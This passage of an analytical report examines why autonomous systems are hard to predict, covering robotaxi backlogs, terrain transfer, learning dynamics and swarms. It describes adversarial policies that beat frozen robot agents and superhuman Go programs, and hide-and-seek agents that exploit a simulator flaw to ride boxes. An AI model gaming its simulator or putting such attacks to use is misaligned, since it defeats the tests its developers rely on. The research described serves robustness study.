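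A real ridge blocks the links that cross it and leaves the rest intact, rather than shortening every link equally. In the example with a 1.5 km range, the group has about 307 links, of which about 21 cross the middle of the square. A ridge along that line that blocks all 21 cuts the group in two but reduces the average number of neighbours only from 6.1 to 5.7. A commander watching the average would see almost nothing wrong, even though a sighting in the western half would never reach the eastern half. To foresee this, a planner needs to know where the ridge is relative to the aircraft. The average, a coarse description of the kind discussed in the previous section, doesn't include that information.

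Aircraft are not positioned at random either. The valley swarm's 300-metre spacing rule would protect its radio links but would also cause the halts that the decoys exploited.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also reports that confirmation requests spiked, the remote staff fell behind, and the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

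Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual volume, and at about 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. Over the whole period, its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car that cannot proceed without outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

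KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. That number seems to be of stops, not cars, since Waymo counted 1,593 stops among 829 vehicles. Waymo said that some stops had causes other than dark signals, such as erratic drivers and ordinary traffic, and that nobody can be certain a car needed help without an expert review of each stop. The total therefore overstates the backlog's direct effect, though the waiting cars also worsened congestion, which may have caused some of the other stops.

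City officials said the stopped cars disrupted emergency services. SFCTA reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and KQED reported that one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told KQED that its own crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two.

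Cars that can each handle a dark traffic signal may still come to a halt together, as a simple queue with invented figures shows. Suppose 300 cars are driving in the affected area, and ten remote workers each need two minutes per request, so together they can answer five a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every two hours of driving. That makes 2.5 requests a minute, which the workers can easily handle.

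When the traffic signals go dark, each car asks for help once every half hour of driving. At first the 300 cars send ten requests a minute, twice what the workers can answer, so the number of waiting cars grows. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing when only 150 cars are still moving. The other 150 are stopped in the street. A fourfold rise in requests per hour of driving has lengthened the typical wait from two minutes to about thirty.

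This calculation omits the effect of stopped cars on traffic. A stationary car makes the junction harder for the next car to cross, which may prompt another request. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He suggested that some cars might have to be freed before others, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat every car as independent. He also speculated that sorting and assigning requests poorly could make delays escalate beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo's account confirms the backlog but not that poor handling of requests made it worse.

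Philip Koopman, the safety researcher cited earlier with Widen, told Fortune (2025) that he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He called it an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended the service as soon as the problems began. He is right that Waymo lacked capacity, but the cars' rule of waiting for an answer was also part of the cause. Waymo first said that it had set up the confirmation checks during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. In the example above, halving the requests would clear most of the queue.

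A different jam followed on 4 July 2026, after the city's fireworks. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) passed on a report that a line of Waymos had stopped behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. Human drivers further back slowly realised the robotaxis were not moving and overtook them one by one. ABC7's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymo cars were stranded, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. The changes Waymo made after December dealt with dark traffic signals, but this queue formed behind a stopped car.

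### Moving to unfamiliar ground

The checks that worked in small outages but failed in a large one transferred poorly. Engineers say a system transfers well if it performs about as well in new surroundings as it did where they developed it, whether that was another site or a simulator. A high success rate where they developed it doesn't guarantee this, because the rate is an average over the situations found there.

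An off-road vehicle might complete 99 per cent of one-kilometre stretches on open track and 80 per cent of those through tall grass. At a test site with 90 per cent open track and 10 per cent tall grass, it would complete 97.1 per cent of stretches overall. At a new site with 40 per cent open track and 60 per cent tall grass, the same vehicle, performing just as well on each kind of ground, would complete 87.6 per cent. If the stretches are independent, its chance of finishing a ten-kilometre route would fall from 75 per cent at the test site to 27 per cent at the new one.

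Engineers can correct for this if they know the mix of ground at the new site and have tested the vehicle on each kind. If the new site has deep snow and they have never tested in snow, they have no figure for it to include in the average. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists a related problem among its main challenges, which is that opaque software and AI components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". It also covers automatic domain randomization, a method in which a simulator varies features such as lighting, friction and layout over widening ranges. This makes the new site more likely to resemble conditions the system has already encountered, but only in the features that the developers chose to vary.

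The mix of situations the vehicle meets also depends on its own choices. If it mistakes tall grass for a solid wall and steers away, it may spend the day on a soft river bank that the planned route barely touches. Correcting the average for the whole site would then give the wrong answer, because the vehicle does not cover the site evenly. As with Simon's ant, each turn determines which obstacle comes next.

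A modest difference between sites can make a fixed design fail. Suppose a drone flying through a forest needs 15 metres to notice a tree and steer round it, and would hit any tree whose centre lies within half a metre of its line of flight. If the forest has 400 randomly placed trees per hectare, a tree blocks the next 15 metres of the drone's path 45 per cent of the time. With 1,000 trees per hectare, the figure is 78 per cent. The drone is then dodging most of the time, and dodging one tree often puts it on a line towards another, even if its camera recognises every tree.

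*Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy* (Grabowski and Rajkowski, 2013), a survey of US defence documents, describes a concern about brittleness, meaning that a complex system works properly under normal conditions but fails catastrophically under worse ones. It quotes a 2012 directive on autonomous weapons that required testing to include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior resulting from the effects of complex operational environments". It also describes a Black Hawk helicopter that flew through a valley near San Jose that year with nobody on board. The helicopter flew for two hours at 200 feet above the ground, scanning the terrain with a laser, and then found a landing place in a forest clearing. A single flight can't show how often the helicopter would succeed in other valleys.

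When a system fails on unfamiliar terrain, engineers need to know whether it misperceived its surroundings or failed despite perceiving them correctly. They also need to know whether a machine operating alone could have failed in the same way.

| Failure | Did a machine misread something? | Could it happen to one machine alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi drives over a lit firework | Yes, or it misjudged the danger | Yes |
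| Vehicle keeps re-entering a closed gully | No | Yes |
| Drone flies too fast for the forest | No | Yes |
| Ridge cuts a group's radio links | No | No |
| Robotaxis wait in a backlog at dark signals | Not necessarily, since they were unsure and asked | No |
| Robotaxis queue behind a disabled one | Possibly, if they took it for ordinary traffic | No |

Only the firework failure resembles an ordinary perception error, and training on more pictures of fireworks might prevent it. The gully and forest failures can happen even when the machine perceives its surroundings correctly, because its rules or its speed do not suit the ground. The split group and the backlog occur only when several machines operate in particular surroundings, so testing one aircraft or one car at the new site would not reveal them.

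The queue behind the disabled robotaxi is harder to classify. Waiting briefly behind a stopped vehicle is sensible when traffic is about to move. But when the vehicle in front is another robotaxi waiting for the same reason, each waiting car gives the next one a reason to wait. Better recognition of broken-down cars would help the first car in the line, but the cars behind it would also need a rule for telling a line of waiting robotaxis from a traffic jam.

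## How adversaries make outcomes harder to predict

An adversary can observe a system and then choose how to respond, which makes outcomes harder to predict. An opponent who watches a drone's flight on Monday may have moved a jammer onto its route by Tuesday, whereas a ridge that blocks the drone's radio will be in the same place whatever the drone did. In the formula *Y* = *F*(*p*, *q*, *t*, *a*, *c*), the opponent's policy *q* can therefore depend on the system's policy *p*, while the shape of the ground and the strength of the wind do not.

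Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems*, point out that most research on the resilience of such systems deals with random and natural disturbances. For deliberate attacks, they propose measuring resilience by the lowest cost at which an attacker can force the system into an undesired state. A weakness that appears in one situation out of ten thousand will rarely matter when disturbances are random, but an attacker who can easily recreate that situation may exploit it every time.

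### Average and worst-case success

Suppose engineers test a driverless supply vehicle against three tactics that an opponent might use to stop it, with equal numbers of runs against each:

| Opponent's tactic | Vehicle gets through | Share of test runs | Share of attacks once the opponent has adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke across the road | 0.95 | one third | none |
| Radio jamming | 0.90 | one third | none |
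| Moved road markers | 0.40 | one third | all |
| Overall success | | 0.75 | 0.40 |

An engineer who knows how much tall grass there is at a new site can correct the test average for it, because the amount of grass does not depend on how badly the vehicle drives through it. An opponent, however, will move the markers more often if the vehicle handles this badly. The opponent can discover that weakness without seeing the test report. If it tried each tactic ten times, it would stop the vehicle about once with jamming, perhaps once with smoke, and six times by moving the markers.

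Making the vehicle succeed every time against smoke would raise its average success rate from 75 to 77 per cent, but would not help against an opponent who moves markers. A redesign that succeeded 70 per cent of the time against every tactic would have a lower average in the test, but would do much better against an opponent who adapts. The average is therefore a poor guide to which design is better against such an opponent.

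The figure of 0.40 is pessimistic if the opponent lacks the time or people to move markers, and optimistic if the opponent has a fourth tactic that nobody tested. If the list of tactics were complete, the planner could promise at least 0.40 without knowing the opponent's habits, but military opponents keep adding to the list. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes commanders on both sides who observe and model each other, so that their surroundings evolve together and nobody can predict them with certainty.

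Success against a single opposing policy is even weaker evidence of how a system will perform against other opponents. The Wall Street Journal's *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes* describes a simulation at Beihang University in which five defending drones, modelled on hawks, destroyed five attackers in 5.3 seconds. The attackers dodged in a way modelled on doves. The result shows how well the defenders performed against that way of dodging, and an opponent who had seen it fail would dodge differently.

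### Random by design

A system can protect itself from an observant opponent by choosing at random. In the game of matching pennies, two players each put down a coin. One wins if both coins show the same face, and the other wins if they differ. A player who always shows heads will lose every round once the opponent notices, but one who chooses heads or tails at random, with equal probability, will win half the rounds on average whatever the opponent does.

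A mixed strategy is a rule that picks actions with fixed probabilities. Two players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own. In matching pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each face half the time.

The best mix isn't always even. Suppose a driverless convoy can take a northern or a southern road, and an ambusher can cover only one of them. The convoy always gets through on the road without the ambush. If it runs into the ambush, it gets through 40 per cent of the time on the northern road, which has some cover, and never on the southern one. If it takes the northern road with probability *x*, its chance of getting through is

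1 − 0.6*x* if the ambush is in the north, and *x* if it is in the south.

The two are equal at *x* = 0.625, which gives the convoy a 62.5 per cent chance wherever the ambusher waits. With any other mix, the ambusher could lower that chance by choosing the right road. A convoy that always went north would get through only 40 per cent of the time once the ambusher had noticed.

According to *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, people are bad at choosing moves at random, and an opponent can exploit any pattern in their moves. A machine with a good random number generator does not have this difficulty.

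The convoy's commander, however, can no longer know in advance which road it will take. Feldman and colleagues describe a wider form of this conflict, between weapon systems that people can trust to behave predictably and systems that respond flexibly to unpredictable conditions. One reply is that individual acts can vary within predictable bounds. When the road is chosen at random, the commander still knows that the convoy will use one of two approved roads, the latest time it can arrive on either, and that its chance of success is 62.5 per cent. If the convoy always went north, the commander would know its route but not whether its chance of success was 100 per cent or 40 per cent, because that depends on where the ambusher is.

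The reply works only if the commander would accept every option within the bounds. If the southern road passes a hospital, she may have to rule it out, and then the ambusher knows where to wait. The 62.5 per cent figure also holds only if there is a single ambush. An opponent who learns that there are only two roads may bring enough people to cover both.

### When two learners do not settle

The convoy's planner could calculate the best mix because all the probabilities were known. Opponents in the field have to learn from experience, and their learning may not bring them to an equilibrium. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) explains why, using rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours rock, the other starts to play more paper. The first player then plays more scissors, and the bias can keep circulating between them.

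Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, turned this into equations. Each player has three probabilities, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, for the three moves. A move's probability grows when the move earns more than the player's average and shrinks when it earns less:

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ* × (average payoff of move *i* − average payoff of all the player's moves)

Both averages are calculated against the opponent's current mix, which is changing by the same rule. A win scores 1 and a loss −1. A tie gives ε to one player and −ε to the other, so one player's gain is always the other's loss.

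With ε = 0, as in the ordinary game, simulated players moved in regular patterns around the equilibrium without reaching it. The motion was chaotic from three of the five reported starting points with ε = 0.25, and from four with ε = 0.5. The highest error growth rate at ε = 0.25 was λ = 0.049 per unit of time, so by the horizon formula given earlier, a forecaster who can tolerate a hundredfold increase in error can predict about 94 units ahead. Regular and chaotic paths also lie so close together that it is impossible to tell in advance which kind an arbitrary starting point will produce.

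Each player's average payoff over a long time is still predictable, because it equals the player's payoff at the equilibrium. But the payoff at any given step can be far from that average, so the average is of little help to a commander who must win this week's engagement.

The result depends on the assumptions that the players never forget, that they adjust smoothly in tiny steps, and that ties favour one of them. *Coupled Replicator Equations*, which extends the model, found that players whose memories fade can fall into repeating cycles as well as chaos. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, added mistakes to the learning rule. Some patterns of mistakes produced chaos, while others suppressed it and led the players to the equilibrium.

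Real players may also change how they learn. Sato and colleagues note that if one player's learning follows a regular path, an opponent who can extrapolate that path will exploit it. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end either at the equilibrium or in chaos, because in both cases neither side can gain by forecasting the other. Human players may not reach either state. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) reports persistent cycles in a laboratory experiment.

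Most contests offer more than three moves. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, a paper whose journal version appeared in 2013, simulated two players with 50 moves each and randomly drawn payoffs. Each player keeps a score *Qᵢ* for every move and updates it at each step:

*Qᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − α)*Qᵢ*(*t*) + average payoff of move *i* against the opponent's current mix

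The player then chooses move *i* with probability proportional to e^(β*Qᵢ*). The parameter α sets how quickly the player forgets old results, from 0 for perfect memory to 1 for no memory, and β sets how strongly the player responds to differences in score.

In Galla and Farmer's study of two players learning a game, the players' strategies usually settled when one player's gain was nearly the other's loss and memories were short, but usually failed to settle when the payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. In the most complicated runs, the probability of a move could stay as low as 10⁻⁷² for long periods before the move suddenly became one of the likeliest choices. An opponent would need an unreasonable amount of data to forecast such behaviour from past play. Galla and Farmer conjecture that no learning method can master some games of this kind.

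Players can settle into a stable result without having learned to play well. With α = 1 and the simulations' β of 0.01, a player would choose a move that earns one point more than another only 1 per cent more often, so it settles partly because it barely reacts to differences in payoff.

Adding players can also make outcomes harder to predict. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) found in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* that, in games with many possible moves, the range of settings in which learning settles shrinks towards zero as players are added. But *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found chaos even in games with two players and two moves each, the same size as matching pennies.

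Chaos does not require opposed interests. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025), Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues studied a large population choosing between two routes that slow down as more people use them. They proved that when the routes take different times under the same traffic, fast enough learning leads to chaos. Unlike the rock-paper-scissors players, this population does worse on average than it would at equilibrium.

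Galla and Farmer's simulations used random payoff tables, which are not models of combat, and strict opposition made learning more stable, so the results do not show that a war between learning machines would be chaotic. However, the most complicated behaviour appeared when the players' interests were only moderately opposed and their memories were long. Enemies who both want to limit their own losses might be in that position.

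### Hide-and-seek

Learning opponents can also discover moves nobody had listed. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers. At each moment, the hiders scored a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each game. Agents could push objects and lock them in place, but they earned no points for doing so.

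Each team's progress changed the problem that the other had to solve:

| Games played (approximate) | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| First games | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
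| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The researchers had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage, and the next two surprised them. Agents could ride a box because the simulator allowed them to push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The researchers did not foresee this, even though they had full access to the rules of their own arena.

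Locking the ramps had worked for the hiders for about 270 million games. A tester who stopped after 300 million would have had strong evidence that the hiders' policy was sound, because the seekers had not yet learned to counter it. Even the final defence was incomplete, since teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box.

The researchers report the six stages from three training runs, so anyone who had watched one run could have roughly predicted the order of events in the next. They also found fewer stages when the arena varied less between games. Box riding would not work for a real robot, so the experiment is better evidence that opponents find overlooked moves than of which moves they will find.

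### Winning by falling over

The hiders and seekers improved together, but an attacker has an easier task if it can train against a machine that has stopped learning. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed this with simulated robots. In one of its games, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. Other researchers had already trained the runner by self-play, in which agents learn by playing against past versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker to beat it. The blocker could play as many games as it needed but had no access to the runner's internal workings.

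The original blocker won 47 per cent of the games and the new one won 86 per cent. The new blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, yet the runner usually failed to reach the line. Its training took 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train the victims.

The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed, typical value. The runner now beat the new blocker 99 per cent of the time, so that blocker had been winning through what the runner observed and not by getting in its way. Seeing the position did help the runner against the original blocker, which had not been trained to exploit this weakness. With the position hidden, the runner lost 78 per cent of those games instead of 47.

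Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone did not cause the failure. The attack was less effective in simulated sumo wrestling, where an attacker that falls loses at once. Attackers there won 62 and 45 per cent of games against two of the three victims, less than ordinary opponents did.

Further training against the attacker protected the victims from it. The researchers then trained a new attacker, which beat the retrained victims by physically obstructing them.

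Gleave and colleagues justify keeping the victim frozen by noting that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. This makes test results repeatable, but it also gives an attacker a target that doesn't change. Letting the system keep learning in the field would remove that advantage but create other risks. In *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a Homeland Security News Wire commentary, the security researcher Ayeza Areej warns that an adversary could distort the data such a weapon learns from, and that its certification may mean less as it changes.

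### Repairing superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so a more capable system might have been harder to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo uses a neural network and searches through possible continuations, and it plays better when it searches more positions per move.

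Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and trained another attacker against the repaired version. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level, and 72 per cent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Training this attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

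Ordinary amateurs can beat the attacker that defeats KataGo, a Go program that beats professionals. Ranking systems by strength therefore does not show which opponents are dangerous to them. A tester who invited only the best players to challenge KataGo would probably never have seen it lose a ring-shaped group of stones.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three repairs. The column for new attacks gives the attacker's win rate and, in brackets, how many positions the repaired program searched per move:

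| Repair | Result against earlier attacks | Result against new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's developer added hand-written ring positions to its training | Never lost to the original ring attack | 91% (512) for an attack without a ring, 65% (4,096) for a new ring attack |
| Nine rounds of training, alternating between attacker and defender | Beat all eight earlier attackers | 81% (512) for a newly trained attacker |
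| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | Still lost to the original ring attack | Also lost to further ring attacks |

KataGo was already superhuman when it searched 64 positions per move. In the second repair, the newly trained attacker used less than 5 per cent of the computing spent on the defender. *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the success rate of the new ring attack in the first row fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The developer then added examples of both new attacks to the training, but a different ring attack won 56 per cent of games against the updated program, even when it searched 65,536 positions.

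Most of the successful attacks used variations of the same ring. The programs seem to have learned to defend against particular ring shapes, whereas a human player learns the defence once and applies it to rings of any shape. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that trains only against a copy of itself has little incentive to explore positions that both copies misjudge.

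Feldman and colleagues recommend that armed forces use several different models for the same task, so that an enemy who obtains one cannot rely on it to defeat the rest. The Go results suggest this may not be enough. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, ring attacks also work on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and other programs that KataGo's developers did not write. Separate teams can produce systems with the same weakness if they train them in similar ways.

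An enemy would rarely be able to play millions of practice games against a weapon's actual software. But it might capture a machine or practise on a similar one, since the ring attack worked on other Go programs without further training. Go has fixed rules and a small set of legal moves, so a Go program should be easier to defend than a weapon's software on a battlefield.

Policies trained with more recent methods can still be exploited. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several training methods on the fighting game Street Fighter by training a new opponent against each finished policy. Training two players against each other generally produced policies that were harder to exploit than training a single player did, but the new opponents eventually won more than half their games against every one of those policies.

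Outcomes may be hard to predict partly because a system trained against a weak opponent. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, notes that if the attacker's score is the negative of the robot's, the attacker may stop improving, and the robot then becomes good at resisting a weak attacker. The paper instead gives the attacker a separate reward for making the robot fail in unsafe ways. Testers can also use trained attackers to search for failures.

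### Drone autonomy in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine rely on drones, and The Wall Street Journal reports that signal jamming makes it increasingly difficult for soldiers to control them remotely. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, and other analysts told the newspaper that the jamming has reinforced the Chinese military's interest in drones that can carry out orders on their own.

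The evidence that such drones have already attacked people without human control is weaker. A commentary in Homeland Security News Wire describes a report of 10 June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had used ten "Terminator" drones to identify and attack targets with no human involved. The drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who says the drones had lost their communications link and relied on onboard AI. A developer has a commercial reason to present such drones as effective, and the commentary cites no independent confirmation.

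In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its wreckage contained an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself. If it had no antenna, nobody was steering it by radio when it struck. Its software may still not have selected the people it hit, because somebody could have set the target before launch and the cameras could have only helped the drone navigate.

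Both incidents involve attacks by autonomous drones, and neither shows how the defenders changed their tactics afterwards. Jamming a control link would no longer help against these drones, so a defender might try to deceive their cameras or shoot them down. The commentary lists camouflage, deception and electronic warfare as possible ways to distort what an AI weapon observes, but doesn't report that anyone in Ukraine has used them against these drones.

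## Teams of agents designed to work together

Outcomes can be hard to predict even without an adversary. A designer who chooses the rules for every machine in a group may still be unable to deduce the group's behaviour from that of a single member. Some designers want such behaviour because it lets the group do things that no member could do alone.

### The Vicsek model

The simplest well-known model of a flock is the Vicsek model, which the physicist Tamás Vicsek and his colleagues introduced in 1995. Its agents move on a plane, all at the same constant speed *v*. At each step, every agent does four things:

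1. It finds all the agents within a fixed distance, counting itself.
2. It works out the average direction in which they are moving.
3. It adds a random error to that direction and turns to face the result.
4. It moves forward.

The new heading of agent *i* is therefore

*θᵢ*(*t* + 1) = average heading of the agents nearby at time *t* + random error

The error is equally likely to take any value from −*η*/2 to *η*/2, so a larger *η* means more noise. The noise represents anything that stops an agent from matching its neighbours exactly, such as a gust of wind or a poor sensor reading. The average has to treat headings as directions rather than ordinary numbers. The average direction of headings of 350, 10 and 30 degrees is 10 degrees, slightly east of north, but averaging the numbers would give 130 degrees and send the agent south-east.

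Physicists describe how well the group agrees on a direction with an order parameter:

*Φ* = |**v**₁ + **v**₂ + … + **v***ₙ*| / (*nv*)

Here **v**₁ to **v***ₙ* are the velocities of the *n* agents, each an arrow with a length and a direction. If all the agents move in the same direction, *Φ* is 1. If two of three aircraft fly north and the other flies east, *Φ* is 0.75. When headings are random, *Φ* is still about 0.09 on average for a hundred aircraft and about 0.26 for twelve, because random arrows rarely cancel exactly.

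With little noise, most agents move in the same direction without a leader. Above a critical level of noise, they wander separately and *Φ* stays close to zero. Thinly scattered agents also tend not to align, because they seldom have neighbours to copy. In the first simulations, *Φ* appeared to rise smoothly from zero as the noise fell past the critical level, but in later, larger ones it jumped. An operator would find a jump harder to deal with, because order would not weaken gradually before it disappeared.

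In simulations of slow-moving agents, the critical noise also grew roughly with the square root of the density. Suppose a swarm of 100 aircraft operates at 80 per cent of its critical noise and then loses 40 aircraft, with the rest still spread over the same area. The critical noise drops to √0.6, or about 77 per cent, of its old value. The remaining 60 aircraft follow the same rules with the same noise, but that noise is now above the critical level, so they stop moving together. As with radio links, the change would be more gradual in a group this small.

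Testing one of those aircraft alone would not reveal the problem. A lone aircraft always has a *Φ* of 1, however noisy its steering, because there is no other aircraft whose heading could differ from its own. Engineers could still measure the steering noise in that test and use it in a simulation of the whole group.

Knowing that the agents will flock is not enough to predict which way they will go. Their rules favor no direction, so the direction they take depends on chance.

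The model omits much of what affects a real swarm. Its agents have no size, cannot collide, turn instantly and always receive their neighbours' headings. There is no terrain, opponent or mission. Researchers have added features such as collision avoidance and attraction between agents, but *Φ* measures only agreement on direction, so a swarm can score 1 even if it crashes into a hillside.

### Weapons that depend on emergence

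*Forged at the Edge of Chaos* (2022), by Byrnes and Olson, two officers in a US Air Force flight test squadron, proposed that armed forces should design weapons around such group behaviour. They define an emergent function weapon as one whose function in battle relies on the emergent properties of many interacting devices. A single device would usually be too limited to do anything useful, and its program does not describe the purpose of the group. A missile, by contrast, contains all the logic it needs. They compare the idea to ants in a terrarium, where four ants wander about with little interaction but perhaps 40 or 400 organise themselves.

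Byrnes and Olson expect four benefits from such teams. Cheap devices with little power or computing capacity could together solve a problem too large for any of them, much as buyers and sellers in a market arrive at prices that none of them could calculate. Commanders would need to plan less. In a search, for example, the route would result from how the devices interact with their surroundings. Designers would have to plan for large numbers of devices from the start, and extra devices should be relatively cheap once the design and the factory exist. Finally, the sensitive information that makes the weapon work would be spread across the group.

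The last benefit seems doubtful for a swarm of identical devices. An enemy who captured one Vicsek agent would have the complete rule and could simulate any number of them. The enemy would still have to guess the group's size and spacing, but might be able to do so by watching it fly.

The second benefit also reduces operational predictability. If the search route depends on what the devices encounter, the commander cannot say beforehand where they will be. Byrnes and Olson accept that emergent properties are hard to predict from the components. They describe how roboticists in the 1990s gave robots simple reactions, such as avoiding obstacles and heading for open space, hoping that together these would get a robot across a crowded square. The approach had some success, but it was hard to predict which behaviour would emerge from the rules and the situations.

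They propose searching for a good design with extensive simulation, perhaps using learning methods, because a weapon's performance becomes apparent only when the whole group runs. They expect "rare, winning combinations of parameters", which suggests that most combinations would not work. A small change to a good combination, such as the loss of some devices, might therefore greatly affect how well it works. Designers who keep whatever does best in a simulator may also select a design that exploits an error in the simulator, as the hide-and-seek agents did when they rode on boxes.

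So supporters and critics of these weapons can agree that testing one device is not enough. They disagree about how much to trust simulations and trials of the whole group. Such tests are easier to trust when the weapon will be used in the same numbers and surroundings that the designers tried.

### When identical machines fail together

Vicsek agents make independent errors, which partly cancel when neighbours average their headings, but machines with the same software may make the same error at the same time. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), an Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) study for the US Department of Defense, warned that autonomous machines that share both design and training are likely to have identical failure modes. This could cause coherent failures, in which machines across a whole force fail in the same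 way, perhaps simultaneously.

Suppose a force has 20 vehicles, each of which fails on 5 per cent of missions, and needs at least 16 to succeed:

| | Failures independent | Failures fully shared |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of vehicles that fail | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that five or more fail | 0.26% | 5% |
| Chance that all 20 fail | about 1 in 10²⁶ | 5% |

The force is about 19 times as likely to fall short when its vehicles share failures as when they fail independently, even though each vehicle is equally reliable in both cases. Engineers who tested one vehicle a thousand times would measure a failure rate of about 5 per cent either way.

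Real failures usually lie between these extremes. If *ρ* is the correlation between the failures of any two vehicles, *n* the number of vehicles and *f* each one's chance of failing, then the variance of the number that fail is

*nf*(1 − *f*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

With 20 vehicles and a correlation of 0.2, the part in square brackets is 4.8. The share of vehicles that fail then varies as much from mission to mission as it would in a force of about four vehicles that fail independently. Engineers can estimate *ρ* only by exposing several vehicles to the same conditions and recording which of them fail together.

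Failures in vehicles running identical software aren't perfectly correlated, because two vehicles a hundred metres apart sense different things. The vehicles are most likely to fail together when the whole force encounters the same unusual condition, such as a dust storm or a faulty software update. Waymo's cars encountered such a condition when traffic signals went dark in San Francisco, although the cars asked for help and did not necessarily misjudge anything. An opponent who discovers a weakness can deliberately create the condition that triggers it.

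Sparrow and colleagues do not expect simple automation to cause new testing problems. An anti-lock brake compares an easily understood sensor reading with a threshold, so testers have a good chance of finding a shared fault before the factory copies it into a million cars. They argue that more complex systems have too many possible combinations of inputs, memory, missions and actions for testers to try even a representative sample. A fault can then survive testing and reach every machine in the force. Buying from several suppliers might make the machines less likely to fail together, but separately built systems can share a weakness, as the ring attacks on Go programs showed.

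### Teams of language-model agents

The members of a team can be software as well as vehicles. Byrnes and Olson note that an emergent function weapon could consist of software packages running on different computers. A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to decide what to do next. It usually has access to tools and a memory. In a common arrangement, an agent called the orchestrator divides a task into parts, gives each part to a subagent and combines the results.

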